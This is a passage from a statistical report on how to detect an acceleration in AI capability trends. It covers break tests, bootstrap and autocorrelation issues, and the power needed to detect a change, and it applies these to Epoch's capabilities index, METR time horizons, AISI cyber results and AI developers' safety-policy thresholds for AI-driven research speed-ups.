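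The wild bootstrap keeps each residual at its own date and randomly flips its sign, so GPT-3.5 always gets an error of about the same size as its real one, and that error is never assigned to GPT-5. In Namba's simulations with 10 and 50 observations, the method had rejection rates of 3.2% to 6.2% when the residuals came from a single line through the whole series, and as high as 7.5% when they came from two separate lines. The single-line version was slightly less accurate than drawing residuals within each side of the break, but it detected real breaks much more often in series with 15 observations on each side.

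When the break date of a benchmark series is unknown, the wild bootstrap is more practical because it doesn't require the analyst to specify where one side ends. The analyst fits a single line, randomly flips the signs of its residuals to create artificial series, repeats the full break search on each one, and records the largest statistic. The statistic should allow for unequal variances. Otherwise, the largest value will tend to come from splits with a few noisy models on one side, which makes a real break elsewhere harder to detect.

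Namba's simulations all had at least 10 observations on each side of the break. With only eight or nine, a few large residuals determine most of the result. On the early side of the September split, these are mainly the residuals of Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The wild bootstrap also doesn't account for dependence, because flipping signs at random removes any correlation between neighbouring errors.

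### Errors that move together

The errors in a frontier series have several shared sources. OpenAI made ten of Epoch's 17 models, including six of the eight from September 2024 on, and related models may share whatever makes their scores unusual. All the models are also tested on overlapping sets of tasks. The frontier rule adds to the dependence, because a score that beats an overestimated record is more likely to be an overestimate too.

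Shared errors reduce the amount of information in the data. If m models have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With eight models and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average is only as precise as that of 1.8 independent models. An error shared equally by all the models after a break looks like a jump in level and has little effect on the slope. The slope does change if only the newest models share the error, for example because only they took a benchmark whose difficulty Epoch had misjudged.

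Resampling models cannot reveal an error that many scores share. When Epoch drew new samples from its list of 149 models, each model kept its published score. If a misjudged benchmark had raised every 2025 score by two points, the 2025 models in every sample would be two points too high, and the samples would still give similar results. The resulting interval is probably too narrow, because it accounts for how much the break depends on which models are in the list but not on which benchmarks are in the index.

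A hierarchical bootstrap, like the one Kwa and colleagues used for the doubling time, resamples the tasks instead. METR now has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The bootstrap draws families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, because ten variations on one problem provide less information than ten unrelated problems.

To study a trend, the analyst has to score every model on the same draw of tasks, then rebuild the frontier and search for the break again. A draw with many easy tasks then raises all the horizons together. Drawing each horizon independently from METR's published intervals loses this dependence, because each interval comes from a separate bootstrap. GPT-5 could be scored on an easy set of tasks and Opus 4.5 on a hard one, although both took the same test. Independent draws therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about the slope and understate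 the uncertainty about the overall level.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks, and Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Resampling the tasks would show how much a recent acceleration depends on a few tasks like these.

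A task bootstrap gives little information about other kinds of tasks when there are few tasks to resample, as in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn had only eight. It also leaves out errors in the data attached to each task. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. When nobody completed the task and a researcher had to guess its length, the 80% range widens to a factor of four in either direction. Every model's horizon depends on the same task lengths, and METR's intervals don't include the errors in them.

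The equivalent for the ECI would be to resample the benchmarks, re-estimate all the capability scores, rebuild the frontier and search for the break each time. This requires the underlying benchmark results, not just the 17 published scores. Early models with only four or five results would sometimes lose most of them, which would add more uncertainty to the slope before 2024 than to the slope since.

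### Errors that persist over time

Errors can also be autocorrelated, meaning that each one resembles the one before it. In the simplest model, AR(1), each error is ρ times the previous error plus new noise. Giles and Scott (1991), in *Some Consequences of Using the Chow Test*, found that such errors can considerably distort the test's rejection rate. In a long, evenly spaced series, the true variance of a slope is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what the ordinary formula gives. With ρ = 0.5, the true variance is three times as large, so a slope test at the 5% level would find a change in about 26% of series that have none.

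ρ is hard to estimate from a short series. Around a single line through Epoch's 17 models, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.47. Persistent errors could cause this, but so could fitting a single line across a real break. With separate lines fitted on each side of September 2024, the correlation is 0.23 among the earlier models and −0.38 among the later ones. Independent errors would give an average of about −0.24 on each side, because fitting a line to so few points makes neighbouring residuals tend to have opposite signs. Neither value is far enough from −0.24 to show that the errors are dependent.

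In 2009, Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu published a test for a change of trend that doesn't require the analyst to know how persistent the errors are. It estimates ρ from the residuals, corrects the estimate for its downward bias, and sets it to 1 if it is close to 1. It then subtracts ρ times the previous observation from each observation, which removes most of the dependence, and tests for a break in what remains. If the break date is unknown, it combines the results for all candidate dates. In long series, the test works whether errors die out or accumulate permanently.

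With 17 models, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 0.2 if the true value is 0.5, so the data could not reliably distinguish weak dependence from errors that hardly fade. The test also assumes evenly spaced observations, but the gaps in Epoch's series range from five days to almost a year. An analyst could let the correlation shrink as the gap grows, but this requires another parameter, and 17 scores are too few to estimate it precisely.

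Permanent errors are plausible for AI capabilities, because developers keep what they learn. A discovery that puts one model above the trend is likely to help later models too, so the series may never return to its old line. If all the errors accumulated in this way, the best estimate of a slope would be the total gain divided by the time it took. That gives 11.5 points a year from Gopher to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14.6 from there to Gemini 3 Pro, an acceleration of 3 points a year instead of 5. Not all the errors can be permanent, though, since Gopher and GLaM came out five days apart and differ by five points, which is more likely to be measurement error than progress. The real errors are probably a mixture of permanent and temporary ones, and the proportions determine how much of the apparent acceleration is a lasting change of pace.

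## How many observations are needed after a break

An analyst can run a break test long before it is likely to detect a break. A separate line fitted after the break needs at least three models to leave any residual, but with only three, the slope is usually so uncertain that the test would miss even a doubling of the pace. It is more useful to know how many models give the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a break of a given size in 80% of the series that have one.

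### Deriving the number

Suppose that m models come out after the break, h years apart, with independent errors of typical size σ. For equally spaced dates, the sum of squares in the slope's standard error is h²m(m² − 1)/12, so

standard error = σ / √(h²m(m² − 1)/12)

A test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis of no change when the estimated change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change is 1.96 standard errors, the estimate exceeds that limit half the time. For the estimate to exceed it 80% of the time, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 in total.

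Epoch's slope before April 2024 was 8.3 points a year. Doubling it adds another 8.3, so the standard error can be at most 8.3/2.8, or about 3.0. The eight frontier models from September 2024 on were released about two months (0.17 years) apart. The smallest σ in the table, 1.3 points, comes from their scatter around their own line, and the largest, 4.2, comes from the scatter of the nine earlier models. The middle value, 2.85, is the root-mean-square residual of Epoch's kinked line through all 17 models.

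If the two lines must meet, the new line has a fixed starting point, and the sum in the formula becomes h²m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6, which is larger. The table gives the number of new models needed in each case. All the calculations in this section, including the table, are original to this report.

| Typical error σ | Level may jump, old line known | Level may jump, old line estimated | Lines must meet, old line known | Lines must meet, old line estimated |
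|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.85 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 4.2 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 10 |

At one record every two months, five models take about 10 months, eight take 16 and ten take 20.

Each new model adds an observation and lengthens the period that the line covers, so the standard error falls quickly, roughly in proportion to m^-1.5, where m is the number of models since the break. Waiting twice as long at the same release rate cuts it by about 65%, while doubling the number of releases in the same period would cut it by only about 30%. Smaller changes still take much longer to detect. If the ECI had accelerated by 40%, as Epoch found for METR's time horizons, a test that treats the old line as known would need 8, 14 or 18 models, and it would take three years for 18 to be released.

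### Why the real numbers are higher

The columns for a known old line are calculated as if the old trend were known exactly. In practice, that line is estimated from the nine models before September 2024, and its slope has a standard error of 1.3 points a year. This uncertainty makes little difference if the level may jump at the break, but if the two lines must meet there, it removes almost the whole advantage of knowing the old line, because the new line's starting point has a standard error of 2.4 points. An analyst who assumes a kink to get a verdict from three models therefore needs a more precise estimate of the old trend than these data provide. A short record before the break limits the test in the same way, which is a problem for young benchmarks such as WeirdML.

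The analyst also has to estimate σ. Estimating it from five new models alone leaves only three degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% critical value from 1.96 to 3.18. The true change then has to be more than four standard errors for 80% power, instead of 2.8. If the analyst estimates separate variances before and after the break, the second column of the table becomes 6, 9 and 11.

Searching for the break date again raises the number of models required. Andrews's critical value of 8.68 for a kink found by searching corresponds to 2.95 standard errors, so the change has to be about 3.8 standard errors, and the analyst needs roughly a fifth more models. Errors that models share raise all these requirements further.

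The series since September 2024 has eight new models. With that many models and separate variances, the smallest change such a test would detect 80% of the time is about 5.4 points a year, slightly more than the estimated change of 5.2.

Health researchers have the same problem with interrupted time series, such as monthly prescriptions before and after a new rule. The Cochrane group that reviews studies of how health care is organized accepts series with at least three observations on each side. That is enough to fit a line to each side, but it doesn't ensure adequate power. In *Sample size and power considerations for ordinary least squares interrupted time series analysis*, Hawley, Ali and colleagues (2019) simulated series with 12 observations on each side and found that most analyses were still underpowered if each observation came from few patients.

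By the formula above, 12 observations on each side can detect a change of slope of about a third of σ per observation. A doubling of the slope on the ECI adds 1.4 points per release, which is a third of σ in the noisiest case and slightly more than σ in the most precise one. Fewer than 12 models on each side can therefore be enough to detect a doubling. Using more benchmarks per model, like including more patients per observation, reduces measurement error but not the real differences between a model and the trend.

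### Simulated accelerations in the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how long it takes to detect an acceleration. In their example settings, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030. Capabilities rise by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale until the start of 2027, then faster. Thirty benchmarks get steadily harder over the decade, and each model is scored on a random quarter of them. Ho and colleagues discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, estimated capabilities from the rest as they did with real data, and fitted a two-piece line with an estimated break date to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

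With moderate noise and every model accelerating, they detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise eightfold, from half to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The formula above gives nearly the same factor, 8^(2/3) = 4, because m grows in proportion to σ^(2/3). Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

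The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on how soon it was detected. According to the formula, a fourfold pace should be detectable in about half the time a doubling takes, because the change in slope is three times as large, but in the simulations it was detected only slightly sooner. Some of the quickest detections may have been false alarms caused by noise, which would occur at about the same rate whatever the true acceleration.

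Ho and colleagues also ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that progress had just accelerated, a detection would raise that to only about 40%, even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A public summary by Epoch AI gives the two-to-three-month figure but omits the false alarm rate.

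Two to three months is also optimistic for real data. The simulation adds 60 models a year, or 15 in three months, though not all of them set records. Epoch's real series has usually gained one or two records every three months since September 2024. The example's noise level of 0.05 units equals about five weeks of progress at the old pace. Recent frontier models scatter around their trend line by a similar amount, but models released before September 2024 scatter by half a year of progress.

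### Why a slope ratio is not a significance test

Unlike a significance test, a fixed threshold for the ratio of two slopes doesn't adjust to the noise or the number of observations, so its false-alarm rate can vary widely with both. The next table gives the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 when the true slope has not changed. It assumes that the break date was fixed in advance and that the analyst knows the old slope, 8.3 points a year, exactly.

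| New models | σ = 1.3 | σ = 2.85 | σ = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 32% |
| 5 | below 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 8 | close to 0 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The same rule can be far too lenient with three models and far too strict with eight. A search for the break date would raise all these rates. The rule also handles real changes badly. If the pace has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio is above 2 about half the time. More data don't improve this, because they only concentrate the estimates around 2.

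On the real frontier, Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under their threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. A ratio of 1.95 with a narrow interval would be much better evidence of an acceleration than a ratio of 3 from three noisy models, but only the ratio of 3 would meet the threshold.

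The slope ratio in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) has a similar weakness. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, a ratio above 1 counts as a sign that the trend has bent upwards, but in a series without a break, the ratio would be above 1 about half the time.

### One or two new models

People often want a verdict as soon as one impressive model comes out. One model cannot establish a new slope, but an analyst can test whether it fits the old line. Chow's predictive test does this for any number m of new models:

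F = [(RSS of one line through all models − RSS of the old line) / m] / [RSS of the old line / (n − 2)]

where n is the number of old models. The critical value comes from the F distribution with m and n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a single new model, F is the square of its distance from the extended old line, divided by the standard error of that prediction.

The line fitted to the nine frontier models released before September 2024 predicts a score of 132.9 for o1-mini, which scored 136.4. The gap of 3.6 points gives an F statistic of 0.5, below the 5% critical value of 5.6. A single model released that day would have needed to score above 144 for the gap to be significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about that score seven months later. Adding o1, which scored 7.2 points above the line, raises F to only 1.1, still below the critical value of 4.7.

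The predictive test finds no significant break even with all eight new models, giving an F of 0.8 against a critical value of 3.7, although the two-line Chow test at the same date gives a significant F of 5.1. The predictive test has little power against a steady change of slope because it allows for any kind of departure from the old line, which uses a degree of freedom for every new model. It also compares the new models' errors with the error variance of the old models, which was about ten times as large as that of the new ones. A new record in January 2026 would have been a significant departure from the line through the eight new models if it was about 4 points above that line.

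*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) proposes a test that doesn't require normal or independent errors. The analyst calculates a statistic from the last m residuals, then does the same for every block of m consecutive observations in the older data. The p-value is the share of older blocks whose statistic is at least as large as the one from the last m residuals. If neighbouring errors tend to be similar, so do those in the older blocks, and the comparison remains fair.

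The method needs about 20 blocks from before the break for a result to be significant at the 5% level. Nine old models give only eight blocks of two neighbouring models, so a new block that deviates more than all of them is the most extreme of nine, which would happen about 11% of the time without a break. The method also requires the errors to behave the same way throughout both periods, and the published intervals for the frontier models suggest that they don't.

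In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, concluded that it was too early to tell whether two new results were an isolated departure or part of a new, faster trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the results, which measure a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The two new results, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

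This caution was justified because both models came out in April 2026, so the pair contains almost no information about a new slope. Their large lead also looks more like a jump in level than a change in slope. If the doubling time had halved from 4.7 months, a model released four months after that change would have a horizon only 1.8 times as long as the old trend predicts.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Both models had a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Two models completing all or nearly all of the same six tasks is also weaker evidence than two independent measurements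 would be.

AISI tested whether its earlier trend depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the old trend but doesn't show whether a new one has begun. Adding one model also hardly changed the longer trend in METR's data for broader software tasks, where AISI found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 with it.

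### Testing after every release

An analyst watching for an acceleration will test again after each new record, which adds false alarms just as searching many dates does. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that repeatedly testing an average at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm after five tests and 19% after ten. The rates are somewhat higher for a slope, because its estimate changes more from one test to the next. An analyst who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually find a break in any series. At one record every two months, ten tests take less than two years.

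The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many tests to run and divide the 5% among them, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% over the whole period. With ten planned tests, each uses a significance level of 0.5% and a critical value of 2.81 instead of 1.96. When the old line is known and the level may jump, the number of models needed to detect a doubling rises modestly, from 5, 8 and 10 to 6, 9 and 12.

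Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, removed the need to set an end date. The analyst starts with a historical period of n observations that has no break. For each observation, the analyst calculates the error of a prediction from all the earlier ones, divides it by its standard error, and adds it to a running total. If N is the number of observations so far, the analyst reports a break when the total moves further from zero than

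√(N × [7.78 + ln(N/n)])

The sum of N independent errors is typically √N times the size of a single error. To cross the boundary, the sum must reach 2.8 times this typical size at the start of monitoring, and 2.9 times once the series has doubled in length. The boundary widens just fast enough that a stable series has a 5% chance of ever crossing it.

This protection holds for long series with independent errors of equal variance. In Epoch's series, the historical period can also change between tests, because the old scores are not final. The running total also reacts slowly if a break comes late, because it still contains all the errors from before the break. Ho and colleagues call their detection rule ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing could reduce its false alarms. None of these methods would keep their detection time of two to three months with a false alarm rate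 of 5% or less, unless the noise was very low.

### Thresholds for the pace of progress

The false-alarm rate has practical consequences because AI developers use the pace of progress as a threshold in their safety policies. Progress could become much faster if AI systems do a large part of AI research, and the policies call for stronger safeguards if it does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared three of these policies in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anthropic's threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, and AI contributions plausibly explain much of the increase. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates but gives no number.

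Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three. A company crosses the threshold when

(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5r₀, with t₂ − t₁ of at least three months

where C₁ and C₂ are the ECI scores of two of its frontier models, t₁ and t₂ are their release dates, and r₀ is the baseline slope. They derive the three months from a rough equivalence between the policies. Double the baseline rate for a year adds a year's worth of extra progress, and so does five times the baseline rate for three months.

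The two conditions differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of 16.4 points a year, so the fivefold rule requires a gain of about 20 points in three months, when 4 would be normal. If the pace had not changed, noise would produce such a gain less than 1% of the time, even with a σ of 4.2. Two scores are therefore enough to avoid most false alarms. But a company whose pace had doubled for a whole year would gain only about 8 points every three months and would almost certainly never cross the threshold. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose the less demanding condition as a floor that all three companies should be able to accept.

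Detecting a doubling takes much longer. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic fits a line to eight of its own frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and gets a slope of 13.6 points a year. If Anthropic released a new frontier model every three months, a test with 80% power to detect a doubling of that slope would need three new models at a σ of 1.3, five at 2.85 and seven at 4.2, which means waiting 9, 15 or 21 months after the pace changed. These numbers allow for uncertainty in the old line, but they assume a single test for a break at a known date.

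Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, shows how much a result based on two scores can vary. Anterola and colleagues read scores of 145 for Opus 4.5 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline, well below five. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead, released two months before Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of 3.3. With the break placed at Opus 4.6, Anthropic's two-piece fit has the slope rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. Over two months, an error of one point in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year.

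The ratio of 2.7 is uncertain too, because the baseline also comes from two scores, those of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If σ is 1.3 for all four scores, the 95% interval is about 1.9 to 3.7. If σ is 2.85, the interval is about 1.3 to 5.3, which includes both a nearly unchanged pace and a ratio above the fivefold threshold.

Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through the eight earlier models. This gap is significant by the predictive test if those models scatter around the line by less than about 1.9 points. Even a significant result would show only that Mythos Preview was unusual. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was 1.0 point above the same line, within the normal range. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't extend the frontier, but its score is a reason to doubt that all of Anthropic's models had moved to a faster trend.

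Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI caused the acceleration, which no test on the scores can establish, because more computing power or a larger model would raise the scores in the same way. Anthropic attributed the gain in Mythos Preview to human research. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on benchmarks of AI research are also rising faster, and whether the use of computing power has changed. They also argue that much faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it would leave less time to prepare for other risks.

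The scores also lag behind the event the policies address. A model's score reflects research done before it existed, so any speed-up it causes can appear only in its successors' scores. A company can delay the evidence further by holding back a release. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but companies do not always publish that date.

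The baseline period has to stay fixed, because a moving baseline can hide a steady acceleration. Suppose the annual gain grows by 40% a year, from 10 points in the first year to 14, 20, 27 and 38 in the next four. By the fourth year, the gain is more than double that of the first. But comparing each year only with the one before gives a constant ratio of 1.4, which never crosses a threshold of two even though the annual gain almost quadruples. Refitting the trend line to all the data after every release causes a milder form of the same problem, because each fast year raises the standard for the next.

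Companies also need to agree on which baseline period to fix. Anthropic's earlier policies referred to 2018–2024, while OpenAI's refers to 2024 alone. Mythos Preview's gain of 43.6 points a year would be more than five times any baseline below 8.7, and Epoch's slope for the frontier before April 2024 was 8.3. The two indices use different benchmarks, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview crossed the threshold, but a company could change the verdict by moving the baseline a year or two, without any change in its models.

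## Other things that look like a break

A break test compares one straight line with one alternative. If the test rejects the line, the line fits badly, but that can happen for many reasons other than a break. Progress may have accelerated gradually. The series may mix two kinds of model, each improving at its own steady pace. Or the measure may have changed while the models kept improving as before. Each explanation predicts something that a break does not, so an analyst can often check which one is right.

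### A smooth curve

The slope keeps rising along an accelerating curve but stays constant after a kink. The table compares both with a straight line on Epoch's frontier series. The accelerating curve is a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², whose slope rises by the same amount every year. All the figures for the quadratic are new calculations from Epoch's published scores.

| Fit | Parameters | RSS, all 17 models | AIC | RSS, without the pre-2023 models | AIC |
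|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 236.8 | 48.8 | 133.7 | 34.3 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 179.6 | 46.1 | 64.2 | 26.8 |
| Kink | 4 | 138.2 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 17.2 |

With all 17 models, the quadratic's slope rises from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The kink's AIC is only 2.5 lower than the quadratic's. Without the four oldest models, the difference grows to 9.5, but it then depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model left before the kink.

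The scores after the bend provide a more direct check. The slope of a quadratic fitted to the 12 models from Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 3 Pro falls from 22 points a year to 9, and the curvature is just significant (p = 0.04). The pace of the ECI therefore rose in 2024 but did not keep rising through 2025, which counts against a continuously accelerating curve. The scores don't show that the bend was sharp, because a change spread over several months would produce nearly the same scores.

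In April 2026, Epoch AI compared more curves on more data. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices of its own, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2. On each of the four measures it fitted eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each kind |
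| Line or kink, chosen by BIC | a + bt, with or without a bend | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

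Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, in case the result depended on which models count. One version kept only the record-setters, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third assigned each day the best score so far. The fourth filled in the days between records with a straight line, which keeps a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress.

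Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured how far its predictions were from the later scores, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion, which Epoch chose in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. Extra parameters reduce this error only if they capture a pattern that continues past the cutoff, so the method needs no separate penalty for them.

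On three measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best, but on any one measure several other accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch checked the rankings by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns, a method it describes as approximate and not a formal test. Epoch concluded that progress had accelerated but that the data could not determine a growth rate.

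A single line predicted best only on WeirdML V2. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch also notes that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, which leaves little statistical power to detect a break.

Six months is too short to distinguish a kinked line from a quadratic, because the two differ mainly in the long run. From November 2025, the kinked line fitted to all 17 frontier models predicts a gain of 7.8 points over six months and the quadratic predicts 8.5, a difference well within the noise. Over three years, they predict gains of 47 and 61 points.

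### Curves that agree about the past

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion about time horizons. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together, and lets ability follow one of four shapes over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that horizons grow exponentially. All four shapes fit the data from METR's 2026 task suite about equally well, but they give very different dates for long horizons at 50% reliability:

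| Shape of the trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Epoch found that a straight line did clearly worse on horizons from the same suite. The scoring methods may explain the disagreement. Epoch scored predictions of later models, while the reanalysis used a general score for predicting left-out data. If that score leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual, a model's other results already reveal its ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the score.

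The reanalysis isn't evidence against a break either. Its main data start in 2023, and according to its appendix, adding older models creates a visible kink that a single smooth trend does not fit well. It does not include a broken-line fit. Thomas Kwa of METR commented that the other shapes would probably fit the record since 2019 poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best.

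Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same kind of data could support the view that a plateau is coming. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a forecast.

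Later models exceeded the plateau that this curve implied. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates for the record-setters on either side of that point are 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was still below it, at 162 minutes according to METR. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes within days, although its interval included the ceiling. Three months later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in the task lengths, is 309 minutes.

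The S-curve had seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, so the early models have almost no effect on them. Predicting zero for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, would add about as much error as missing a 160-minute horizon by 3%. METR avoids this problem by fitting its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such different fitting methods is unfair, and that they tested all the fits only on the data used to make them.

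The second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base-model curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. A line through the logarithms of the same 15 horizons reaches only about five hours by that July, so Opus 4.6 had exceeded both forecasts months before they were expected to separate.

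A plateau at a higher level remains possible. METR objects to fitting S-curves because early data hardly constrain the ceiling, so small differences in the scores can produce very different estimates of the plateau. The task suite cannot currently show whether such a plateau exists, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, their scores will flatten even if their capabilities keep improving.

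### Two kinds of model

A series can bend even if no trend in it changes. In this invented example, developers introduce a new kind of model in period 4:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old kind | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| New kind | – | – | – | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Best score | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

The old kind gains 2 points per period throughout, and the new kind gains 4. A Chow test on the best scores would correctly find a break after period 3, but it would be wrong to conclude that all AI development sped up then. If developers had released both kinds all along and the new kind had gradually taken the lead, there would be no single date when development sped up.

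Epoch's split between reasoning models and other models has this form. It fits a separate level and slope to each group. On the three accelerating measures, reasoning models show a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast as the others.

Splitting the 17-model frontier series into non-reasoning and reasoning models gives the same two groups as splitting it at September 2024. All nine record-setters before that date are non-reasoning models, and all eight from o1-mini on are reasoning models, so this series cannot be used to distinguish a difference between the two types of model from a change in trend at that date. If the series starts at GPT-3.5, as the ECI data in Epoch's comparison do, the slopes are 4.5 points a year for non-reasoning models and 13.5 for reasoning models, a ratio of three.

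The check requires models that set no records. If non-reasoning models released after September 2024, such as GPT-4.5, continue along the old line, the two-kinds explanation is right. If they have sped up too, something else changed that affected all models. Epoch reached the same conclusions using its set of numbered releases, which includes such models. But there are few of them, and any slow progress may be because developers put less effort into a kind of model they were moving away from.

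Including models that the public cannot use may also change what kind of break the trend appears to have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes several unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. With the internal models included, that argument no longer holds, and the slope itself appears to have changed.

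Internal models are useful because they add observations after the suspected break, but they also make dating harder. If a series uses release dates for old models and completion dates for new ones, a new model that finished training three months before its release enters the series three months early. On a trend of 15 points a year, that places it almost 4 points above the line. An unusually slow baseline period can also make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that 2023 to 2025 may have been such a period.

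### A scale that bends the line

Suppose a test has tasks at eight levels of difficulty, and the best model masters one more level in each period. Progress through the levels is steady, but whether the scores form a straight line depends on how many tasks the test has at each level.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level mastered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
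| Score with two tasks per level | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
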